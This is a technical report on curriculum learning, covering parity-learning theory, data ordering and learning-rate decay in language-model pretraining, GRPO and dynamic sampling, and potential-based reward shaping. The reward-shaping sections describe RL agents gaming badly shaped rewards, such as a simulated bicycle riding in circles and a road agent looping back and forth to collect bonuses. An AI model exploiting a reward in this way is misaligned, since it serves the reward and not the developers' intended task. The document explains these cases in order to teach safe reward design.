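A parity function takes d inputs, each +1 or −1, and multiplies k of them together. The learner sees all the inputs and the product, and has to work out which k inputs were multiplied. With d = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets of inputs.

If each of d inputs is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the product of k of them has no correlation with the product of any other set. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain that a guess with four of five inputs right therefore scores no better than any other wrong guess. For gradient methods with limited numerical precision, the computation needed grows roughly as d to a power proportional to k.

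Inputs that are mostly +1 are much more informative. When only one input is −1, the product is −1 if that input matters and +1 if it doesn't. More generally, if μ is the average value of an input, the covariance between a single input and the product is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for an input that matters, and 0 for any other.

If each input is +1 with a probability of 90%, μ is 0.8 and the covariance for k = 5 is about 0.15. If the probability is 50%, μ and the covariance are both 0.

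Biased inputs almost never have −1 in half their positions, and a network trained only on them makes errors on inputs that do. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train on biased inputs first and then on uniform ones. They prove that a two-layer network can then learn any parity with an even k, using computation that grows as a fixed power of d, whatever k is.

Their proof assumes that the developer can request labelled examples with any chosen bias, but most developers have a fixed dataset. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes this assumption. Its dataset contains a small share of sparse examples, which have few inputs at −1, among many dense ones, where about half the inputs are −1. The sparse examples are identified by counting the −1s in each example, and the network trains on them first. For a fixed k of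 at least 6 and a sparse share below about 1/d⁴, the network learns the parity in roughly d steps with this curriculum, but needs at least roughly d² steps when it trains on the same data in random order.

These conditions are far from ordinary training. At d = 100, a share of 1/d⁴ is one sparse example in 100 million. The comparison also requires batches of at least about 10¹⁶ examples, ignoring constants, and assumes that the model sees each example at most once. The lower bound for random order applies to gradient descent with added noise, and nobody has proved it for ordinary gradient descent without that noise. Specialised algebraic methods can solve parities from about d examples without a neural network.

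In the proof, the two layers are also trained separately. The first layer learns from the sparse examples which inputs are relevant, and the second then learns the function from the whole dataset. This avoids the trap in exclusive-or, a parity of two inputs, because the first stage doesn't commit the network to a wrong function.

Abbe and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions in experiments with a network whose four hidden layers trained together. Each example had 100 inputs, and sparse examples had an average of one input at −1. When very few examples were sparse, the network needed about a million examples in random order to learn a parity of five inputs. When 1% were sparse, the network trained with the curriculum learned every parity they tried from 100,000 examples. But when half were sparse, the curriculum slowed learning, presumably because random batches already contained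 plenty of sparse examples.

The benefit also depends on the function being learned. The curriculum hardly helped with the average of a two-input and a six-input parity. For a weighted sum of a five-input parity and a separate six-input one, it helped the network learn only the five-input part.

Cornacchia and Mossel construct functions, called Hamming mixtures, for which this kind of curriculum fails. The label is the parity of one set of inputs when few inputs are +1 and the parity of another set when many are. Training on biased examples can reveal the first set while giving no information about the second. They prove that for any curriculum with a bounded number of stages, there is some Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. They conjecture that shifting the bias gradually would work better. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning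 and Degree Curriculum* (2023) proposes a related method, which enlarges the pool of training examples in stages by raising the number of inputs that may differ from the usual value.

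## Does a curriculum help language models?

Pretraining usually goes through the text once, so the order of the text determines how much a language model has learned when it reaches each passage. Sorting the text can speed up early learning and sometimes improves the final model. The gain depends on the sorting criterion and on how large the model's updates still are when it reaches the best text. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems has a different constraint, because the usual method provides no training signal from a problem whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

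### Easy text first

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for pretraining with a curriculum. They trained more than 200 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, most of them with 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. They ranked the text by six measures of difficulty, including length, perplexity, variety of vocabulary and compressibility, and compared each model's average score on eight tests with that of a model trained in random order.

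Strict easy-to-hard sorting helped mostly during the first 4 billion tokens. By the end, the sorted models were roughly level with the model trained on randomly ordered text, or slightly ahead. Sorting by perplexity worked well at first but less well later, probably because the text with the highest perplexity is often garbled.

The main reported result is that curricula reached the baseline's performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps, but the 45% is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. The largest saving for matching that score in full was about 42%. Measuring savings in steps can also make a small lead in score look large. If the baseline gains half a point over the last 40% of its run, a curriculum with a half-point lead reaches the baseline's final score in 40% fewer steps.

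The more useful finding may be that a curriculum works as a warm-up. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 10 billion sorted tokens, then on 10 billion in random order. It did 2.6% better than a model trained in random order throughout, or 3.5% better if the second stage started from the best saved copy of the model instead of the last one. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the gain was about 3.1%.

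They also checked whether the curriculum worked only as a filter, by postponing bad text. They took the text the model had seen before its best score, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. This model beat the random baseline but not the curriculum, so both the selection and the order seem to have contributed. Some of their schedules also change how much text comes from each difficulty group. With ten groups, the quadratic pacing function takes about 24% of its tokens from the last group and under 1% from the first, while the random baseline takes about 10% from each.

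Elgaar and Amiri trained for much longer. Their models had 14 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens, sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases under every ordering. Random order produced noisier gradients in models of up to 70 million parameters, and signs of trouble in the output layer late in training in models of up to 160 million. The differences were smaller at 410 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, Elgaar and Amiri had the resources to compare only random order with the verb ordering.

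Direction did matter in a small model, where reversing the verb ordering removed much of its accuracy advantage. But sorting also changed the mix of sources at each stage of training. The frequency ordering put more code and question-and-answer pages early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore don't claim to have isolated the effect of linguistic difficulty.

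Training length could explain part of the gap between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' main runs used 20 tokens per parameter, whereas training a 410-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens uses about 730 per parameter. Easy-first ordering also helped image classifiers mainly when training was short. But the two language-model studies also used different difficulty measures and learning rates, which may also have contributed to the gap.

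### How learning-rate decay cancels the benefit

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, a practice called learning-rate decay. Early on, large steps move the model quickly. Later, noise in the gradients makes the model bounce around a good solution, and smaller steps reduce the bouncing.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that this habit has hidden the value of curricula. They sort by quality instead of difficulty, using scores that measure how closely a document resembles good instruction data and popular explanatory posts. The problem arises in four steps:

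1. The curriculum puts the best documents last.
2. The learning rate falls during training, in their setup from 0.003 to 0.00001, a factor of 300.
3. Each update is roughly the learning rate times the gradient.
4. The best documents therefore produce the smallest updates, as if the developers had given them the lowest example weights.

In the ten-point example, the learning rate can greatly change how far the last draws move θ. Suppose θ has settled at 0 and the last ten draws are all 10s. θ ends at about 8.9 with the usual learning rate of 0.1, but at about 0.07 with a rate 300 times smaller.

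Real schedules lower the learning rate gradually, so most of the good text gets more than the minimum rate. A common schedule follows a cosine curve from the peak to the minimum. With the rates above, it gives the last tenth of the text about 1% of the peak rate on average. Another schedule, called warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant for most of training. If it lowers the rate only over the last 18% of training, as Luo and colleagues do, the last tenth of the text gets about 16% of the peak rate on average.

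The experiment used a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, sorting the text from worst to best gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text than random order did. The advantage shrank as the learning rate decay became longer or steeper, and eventually disappeared.

A poorly tuned learning rate can also make a curriculum seem helpful when it isn't. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) traced the apparent benefit of some learned curricula to example weights that rose during training, regardless of which examples received them. It found that with a properly tuned optimiser, training without a curriculum did as well or better.

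### Two remedies

The first remedy is to lower the learning rate less during training. Luo and colleagues got the best results on sorted text when the rate ended at about a third of its peak, whereas randomly ordered text worked best with a final rate close to zero.

The second is to keep the learning rate constant and average the last six checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Averaging cancels some of the bouncing while each update stays large. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests.

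| Learning rate | Random order | Sorted, best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.1% | 49.7% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Constant, last six checkpoints averaged | 49.9% | 51.0% |

Sorting adds about a point in the last row, but the best result beats the best conventional one by only 0.4 points, and differences of half a point may be noise. The cosine row also doesn't fit the argument well, because sorting improved test scores there despite giving a higher loss on held-out text than random order did.

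The gain was larger when good text was scarce. In a second experiment, the model trained on 29 billion tokens of unfiltered web text and then on 5 billion tokens of better text, a stage often called mid-training. Averaging checkpoints added 0.2 points to the conventional result without sorting and 1.2 points with sorting. Combining sorting, averaging and a moderate decay gave the headline gain of 1.64 points (1.68 in the paper's main text).

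The simple explanation doesn't easily explain why sorting within both stages helped but sorting only the better text did not. Luo and colleagues suggest that sorting the first stage lets the model forget harmful documents it saw early. The best remedy also varied. On unfiltered web text alone, averaging with a constant learning rate added 1.1 points, while averaging with a moderate decay added only 0.4. With a different quality score, the moderate decay did better.

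The paper also proves that, in a toy problem, the error does not shrink as the dataset grows if the data is in random order or the decay is steep. With a moderate decay or averaging, eight times as much data cuts the error to about a quarter. But each data point in the toy problem is closer to the right answer than the one before it, so ending on the best data is bound to help, and real quality scores are less reliable than this ordering.

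Giving up learning-rate decay also usually makes the model worse. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that for ordinary pretraining with a well-chosen peak rate, lowering the rate linearly to zero consistently beat the other schedules. One model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate lowered to a tenth of its peak. A fair test of a curriculum should therefore compare it with random order under a good decay schedule. Zhang and colleagues report a fixed learning rate, so their random-order baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be.

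Averaging checkpoints has a similar effect to decaying the learning rate. Suppose six checkpoints are averaged equally. Updates made between the fifth and sixth are present only in the sixth, so the average keeps a sixth of them. Updates made between the fourth and fifth are present in two checkpoints, so the average keeps a third. In effect, averaging applies a short, gentle decay after training, ending at a sixth of the original learning rate, whereas the conventional schedule ended at 1/300. *WSM* generalizes this by choosing averaging weights that imitate a cosine, linear or other decay. It reports better results than warmup-stable-decay when the final stage uses high-quality text.

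### When should the best text arrive?

If late text changes the model too little and early text is partly forgotten, the best place for high-quality text may be somewhere in between. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) looks for that place by completing an ordinary training run, then measuring the finished model's loss on each training batch, in order. A low loss means the model has retained a lot from that point in training. When the learning rate falls in sudden steps, the lowest loss can come well before the end. In a test that inserted the same high-quality text into different tenths of training, the text helped most where this loss curve was lowest.

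*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) tested the timing more directly, with over 250 runs. The main model, with 630 million parameters, trained first on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, which included a fixed amount of maths text. The experiments compared saving all the maths for the end with mixing it into the web text earlier.

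Mixing the maths in earlier gave a lower loss on maths text when the learning rate fell throughout the additional training, but holding it back was better when the rate stayed constant. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best schedule kept the rate high after the maths was added and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained maths. For example, if maths fills the last tenth of a run and the decay covers 40% of that period, the rate falls only in the last 4% of the run.

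Those results therefore favour a short, late decay over no decay, but they measure loss on maths text, and lower loss may not mean better answers to maths problems. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. Raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of training gave the test's best score with warmup-stable-decay but slightly lowered the score with cosine decay.

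A production training recipe already uses this idea. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers sorted the text within each source while keeping the mixture of sources fixed, continued training at a constant learning rate after the decay, and averaged six checkpoints. Sorting within sources also avoids the shift in mixture that complicates Elgaar and Amiri's results.

Strict sorting might still cause forgetting, because easy or low-scoring text never returns. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, tried to prevent this by passing through the range of scores several times. If nine documents have ranks 1 to 9, three passes give the order 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6, 9. Reversing the middle pass gives 1, 4, 7, 8, 5, 2, 3, 6, 9, which avoids the sudden drops from 7 to 2 and from 8 to 3. Their best method uses this zigzag only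 in transitions between longer stretches of rising scores. It beat random order and plain sorting for models of 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Dai and colleagues also found that ending on high-scoring text consistently helped, while starting on it made little difference. Luo and colleagues found less benefit from repeated passes. Under cosine learning-rate decay, splitting the text into three sorted passes did better than plain sorting but worse than random order. At a constant learning rate, plain sorting did best.

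### When every answer gets the same score

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems gives a model a problem, lets it write several answers and rewards the correct ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

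An answer's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

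If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations typically add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but the model still learns nothing from the problem on that step.

If the model solves a problem with probability p and its answers are independent, all eight answers score alike with probability

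p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The table also shows how strongly such a problem pushes the model on average, as a percentage of the push at a success rate of 0.5. These percentages are calculated on the assumption that a single adjustable score sets the success rate through the standard logistic curve.

| Success rate | All eight answers score alike | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 73% |
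| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 25% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 6% |

This is why many methods focus on problems of medium difficulty. Few answers to these problems are wasted, and the model learns more from each group. Generating more answers per problem also helps, but it takes more compute. At a success rate of 0.95, doubling the group to 16 answers still leaves 44% of groups with identical scores.

Developers may most want a model to learn the kind of problem it solves only 1% of the time, even if other problems give a stronger training signal. When one answer in eight is correct, that answer has an advantage of about 2.65, so a rare success has a large effect on training. Developers also have to estimate success rates from a few attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 5% gives eight wrong answers out of eight about two-thirds of the time, so a rule that discarded such problems as impossible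 would remove some the model could learn from.

### Dynamic sampling

DAPO, a training method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, removes the uninformative groups after the model has written its answers. It calls this dynamic sampling:

1. Draw a batch of problems and write a group of answers to each.
2. Discard every problem whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
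3. Draw more problems until the batch is full again.
4. Update the model on the full batch.

If 60% of groups have identical scores, a batch of 512 problems contains only about 205 that the model can learn from. Filling the batch with useful problems means generating answers to about 1,280. The extra answers require more computation, but in some systems they may add less delay than their number suggests, because the slowest few answers determine how long each step takes.

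The filter is an adaptive rule. It excludes a problem that is too hard at first, includes it once the model sometimes solves it, and removes it again when the model always does. Nobody has to rank the problems beforehand. PAIRED trained its maze generator with a similar aim, giving it no reward for mazes that both agents solved or both failed.

Unlike most of the weighting rules in this report, dynamic sampling hardly changes the average direction of training. The groups it discards have zero advantages, so they would have contributed nothing to the gradient. Refilling the batch puts more useful groups in each step, which makes the gradient less noisy, but the relative influence of different problems stays about the same. A rule that trains only on problems with an estimated success rate between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 does change the objective, because it also discards groups that would have contributed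 to the gradient.

In DAPO's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, adding dynamic sampling raised the score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 42% to 50%. The developers added it last, after several other changes, so the gain might have been different without them. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems.

### Easy-to-hard schedules for reasoning

Dynamic sampling cannot help if the model never solves the hard problems. In 2025 Parashar and colleagues proposed E2H Reasoner, which draws mostly easy tasks at first and gradually shifts towards hard ones. They reported clear gains for models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which struggled when trained directly on the hard tasks. They also found that the model overfits to the easy tasks unless these are phased out.

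Starting with easier problems could help because the model learns from a group of answers only when their scores differ. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has mixed scores only 0.8% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 5%, scores are mixed in 34% of groups, so the model learns from the hard problem about 40 times as often.

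The benefit of starting with easy problems then depends on whether skill carries over to the hard ones. If it doesn't, much of the training goes to problems the model soon solves every time, and the hard problems remain as uninformative as before. Studies from 2026 on deductive reasoning, transfer between difficulty levels, difficulty bands and mathematical reasoning found limits or mixed results, and their conclusions are more cautious than those of Parashar and colleagues.

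These results are hard to compare. Toborek and colleagues identify the curriculum's objective as a third source of confusion, besides the difficulty measure and the schedule. Some curricula try to build skills step by step, while others mainly remove noisy or irrelevant data. Using a curriculum as a warm-up is also a different proposal from using one throughout training. Their survey covers only papers from the ACL Anthology, a collection of research on language processing, but the problem extends beyond those papers. For example, Zhang and colleagues end training on the hardest text, while Luo and colleagues end on the highest-quality text, and by some measures the hardest text is among the lowest in quality.

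In reasoning tasks, difficulty can mean the number of steps in a solution, a human rating or the model's own success rate. Only the success rate directly determines whether a group of answers has mixed scores, and it changes as the model learns. Two studies described as training "from easy to hard" may therefore give the model very different amounts to learn from.

A small model that solves almost none of the hard problems has more to gain from easy ones than a larger model that already solves some of the hard ones. Comparing methods after the same number of updates favours those that generate many answers and discard most of them. Counting every generated answer removes that advantage. Random order with dynamic sampling, which filters out problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, already shifts training towards harder problems as the model improves. A schedule that has only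 beaten plain random order may therefore offer no more than this filter would.

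## When can a reward be reshaped without changing the best behaviour?

An agent that almost never reaches its goal can learn from practice on easier tasks or from rewards for progress along the way. Psychologists first used the second method, which they call shaping, to train animals. B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement towards it. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding to the reward or transforming it to guide learning.

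Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used reward shaping to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned the reward for about half of each circle, while it was approaching the goal, and received no penalty for the other half.

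### A bonus with no matching penalty

Klassen (2016) gives a much smaller example of the same problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides named after the paper they present. A road has four places, A, B, C and D, and the goal lies beyond D. Each move between neighbouring places, in either direction, loses 1 point, and the move from D to the goal earns 100. With no discounting, the best policy is to go straight to the goal, which earns 100 − 3 = 97 points from A.

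If we now add a bonus of 3 points for every forward move from A to B, B to C or C to D, a forward move earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. Going from A to B and back therefore gains 1 point, and the agent can repeat this any number of times. Going straight to the goal now earns 106 points, but the agent earns more the longer it delays reaching the goal.

A discount factor limits how much an agent can gain by going back and forth forever, but the loop can still be worth more than reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 51 points and going straight to the goal about 103, so the agent should still go to the goal. At 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 points and the goal about 106, so the agent should keep looping.

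### Rewarding differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus avoids the problem. The developers choose a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, and add this to the reward for each move:

F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor. A bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if the potentials are a poor guide to the task.

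To see why, add up the bonuses along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. Discounting multiplies the second bonus by γ and the third by γ², so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later state, and only the two ends of the path remain:

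γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms disappears if the final state has a potential of zero. It also disappears if the path never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

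Suppose the potentials on the road are −9 at A, −6 at B, −3 at C, and 0 at both D and the goal. A forward move from A, B or C still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now carries a penalty of 3. The table shows the total reward for three routes from A.

| Route | Original reward | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
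| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The one-sided bonus reverses the ranking of the routes. The potential-based bonus adds −Φ(A), which is 9 points, to every route, so the gaps between routes stay the same. Near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, and a policy that was 2 points short of the best is still 2 points short.

The choice of potentials affects how easily the agent learns. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is its optimal value, the most an agent can expect to earn from there. On the road, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. Every correct move then earns 0 in total and every backward move earns −2, so the agent can recognise a mistake after one step.

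Developers don't know the optimal values in advance, but a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 20 steps away had a potential of −25. In another grid, where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, the potential depended on how many flags it had already collected.

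### When other bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus that is not a difference in potentials, there is some environment in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. A developer who knows nothing about how actions lead from state to state cannot rule out that environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, but it doesn't guide the agent.

Other bonuses can also be safe. If the road were one-way, the one-sided bonus of 3 would be safe because the agent could collect it only once at each place. A one-sided bonus of 1.5 would be safe even on the two-way road, because the agent loses 2 points in the original task by going one step forward and back. But if each move lost only half a point, the agent could use the same bonus to gain points by going back and forth.

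Developers who know the task well therefore have more freedom than the converse suggests. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

### What happens when an episode ends

Many tasks run in episodes that end when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The term γ^T · Φ(s_T) then remains in the sum unless the final state has a potential of zero. Suppose an agent can leave a room by one door for 1 point or by another for 0 points. If the potential is 0 behind the first door and 5 behind the second, the second door becomes the better choice when there is no discounting. Setting both potentials to zero restores the original ranking.

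A time limit can cause the same problem, because an agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when the episode stops. The rule also covers the earlier example of a language model that earned 0.01 points per word. If those points came from a potential that rose by 0.01 with each word and dropped to zero at the end, a 300-word answer would lose all 3 points it had earned.

### Shaping as a starting guess

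The theorem concerns optimal policies, but training may stop long before it finds one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, clarified what shaping does in the meantime. His proof covers Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. After every move, Q-learning computes

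error = reward + γ · (highest Q-value in the next state) − (Q-value of the action taken)

and adds a fraction of this error to the Q-value of the action taken.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the potential-based bonus. The other receives no bonus, but each of its Q-values starts at the potential of its state. If both move from A to B on the road, the first learner's error is −1 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 2. The second learner's is −1 + (−6) − (−9), which is also 2. Wiewiora proved that the two learners make identical updates whenever they have the same experiences. They also choose their next action with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as it does in most common methods.

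A fixed potential therefore works as a starting guess, which experience gradually corrects. A poor guess can still slow learning. If Q-values start too low, the first action an agent tries may look better than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps repeating that action. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which such an agent could need a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. If Q-values start too high, untried actions look attractive and the agent explores more. In environments without randomness, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal then grows only polynomially.

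Wiewiora advised setting the initial Q-values instead of adding a shaping bonus when a task has a manageable number of states. He thought shaping might still help when states vary continuously, as they do for a robot.

### Potentials that change during training

Developers may want to revise the potentials as they, or the agent, learn more about the task. Some researchers had assumed that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potentials had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is unnecessary if the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

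F = γ · Φ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(state, time of arrival there)

The terms still cancel, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. For example, suppose B has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives and 8 when it leaves. Adding 3 on arrival and subtracting 3 on departure preserves the cancellation. Subtracting 8 instead would take away 5 points that the agent had never received.

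Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. Each square got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In a second version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. The reward kept changing in both versions. Across 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step route, but they took longer than agents without shaping.

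When the potentials change during training, shaping is no longer equivalent to starting with a particular set of Q-values, because those values are chosen before the later changes are known. Changing potentials can keep influencing where the agent explores throughout training.

The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Shaping with potentials preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In one two-agent game, the agents could try to coordinate for 10 points, at the risk of losing 10 if they failed to match, or take a safe 5. Without shaping, they learned the 10-point solution less than 10% of the time. Random, constantly changing potentials made them learn it more often, and they never settled on the losing combination. The potentials contained no useful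 information about the game, so the benefit must have come from how they changed the agents' exploration.

### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to give advice about actions, such as "move right or down", than to assign a number to every state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to convert any such advice into a potential automatically. Their method learns a second set of values, Φ, for pairs of states and actions, using minus the advice as its reward. Once these values settle, they satisfy on average

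Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γ · Φ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Rearranging gives

γ · Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a)

The left side is a difference in potentials, and the right side is the advice the developers wanted to give.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, using advice that rewarded moves to the right or down. When they added this advice directly to the reward, the agent got worse over time because it found a loop that kept giving it extra reward, as in the bicycle example. When they converted the advice using their method, the agent learned faster than one without advice. The method also did best among those compared on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

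However, if the bonus ends up equal to the advice, the agent receives the same rewards as if the developers had added the advice directly, and that can change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the mistake in the proof that the best policy stays the same. When potentials depend on actions, the sum leaves −Φ(s, a) instead of −Φ(s). This remainder can differ between actions in the same state, so it can change which one looks best.

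An earlier method solved the problem for fixed potentials by adding Φ(s, a) back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potentials needed to be added back, so no correction was needed if they started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the correction has to use the current potentials, which are no longer zero once learning begins.

They demonstrated the failure in a two-by-two grid with a discount factor of 0.3, where reaching the goal earned 1 point and the advice rewarded moves away from it. If the bonus equals the advice, moving away and coming back forever is worth 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10 points, which is more than the 1 point for reaching the goal. The agent did not learn the best route, and more exploration didn't help. The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice, so they did not test whether the agent could recover from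 bad advice.

With the correction, the agent found the best route despite bad advice, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the correction subtracts more from an advised action than the earlier bonuses added.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged and having the agent learn ordinary Q-values and advice values separately. The advice strongly influences the agent's choice of action at first, then less after each episode until it has no influence. This worked with bad advice and sped up learning with good advice, including in the larger grid and on the cart. However, they tuned how long the influence lasted. In the small grid, they removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. Developers who don't know how good their advice is would have to guess how long to use it.

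### Teaching a simulated robot to run

Most early experiments used small grids or simple machines, but Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid that controlled ten leg joints. The original reward was mainly for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for jerky or strained movement. They added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.60 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. One version rewarded these qualities directly at every moment, and another rewarded only changes in them, as differences in potential.

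Over ten runs of each version, the robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based shaping and earned slightly more of the original reward. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the weights on the added rewards when Jeon and colleagues varied them from a tenth to ten times their usual values. Direct shaping kept the robot's body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. The average was 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping, so the height bonus had less influence on the final gait.

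The theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply to this experiment, because Jeon and colleagues used a discount factor of 1 in the bonus and 0.99 elsewhere. They did this because training became unstable when the bonus also used 0.99. One known difficulty with discounting is that the bonus can be negative even when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential. If a state's potential is 0.900 and the next state's is 0.905, the bonus is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004.

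We can calculate what their change did to the objective:

Φ(next state) − Φ(state) = [0.99 · Φ(next state) − Φ(state)] + 0.01 · Φ(next state)

The part in brackets is safe, and the rest is direct shaping at a hundredth of the weight. The unsafe part was therefore small compared with the original reward, even at ten times the usual weight. This probably explains some of the method's tolerance for badly chosen weights.

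The gaits also show that training can end far from the optimum. Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell during fast turns. Either kind of shaping corrected both problems. If training had found the best policy every time, a bonus that hardly changes that policy should have made little difference to the gait.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

In 2026, Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used an AI model that takes both images and text to construct the potentials. Their method has four main steps:

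1. A simulated robot arm explores, and the system saves images of what happens.
2. A vision-language model receives a description of the goal and pairs of images, and picks the image that looks closer to the goal.
3. A second network learns from these choices to give every image a score, which the system converts into a potential between 0 and 0.9.
4. The arm trains on its original reward plus the potential-based bonus, while the system keeps collecting images and updating the scores.

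The original reward was 1 point for each step with the object in its target position, and 0 otherwise. Because this reward still defines the task, Müller and Kudenko could use fairly small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, whose judgements were often wrong. They compared their method with the original reward alone, hand-designed rewards, and a method that adds the learned score directly to the reward.

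Potential-based shaping sped up learning in five of the seven tasks and helped slightly in the other two. On the button-pressing task, it even beat the hand-designed reward. Adding the score directly to the reward interfered with learning on that task and on two kitchen tasks, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch. Each result comes from only five runs, and the runs with the original reward varied widely because many never happened to reach the goal.

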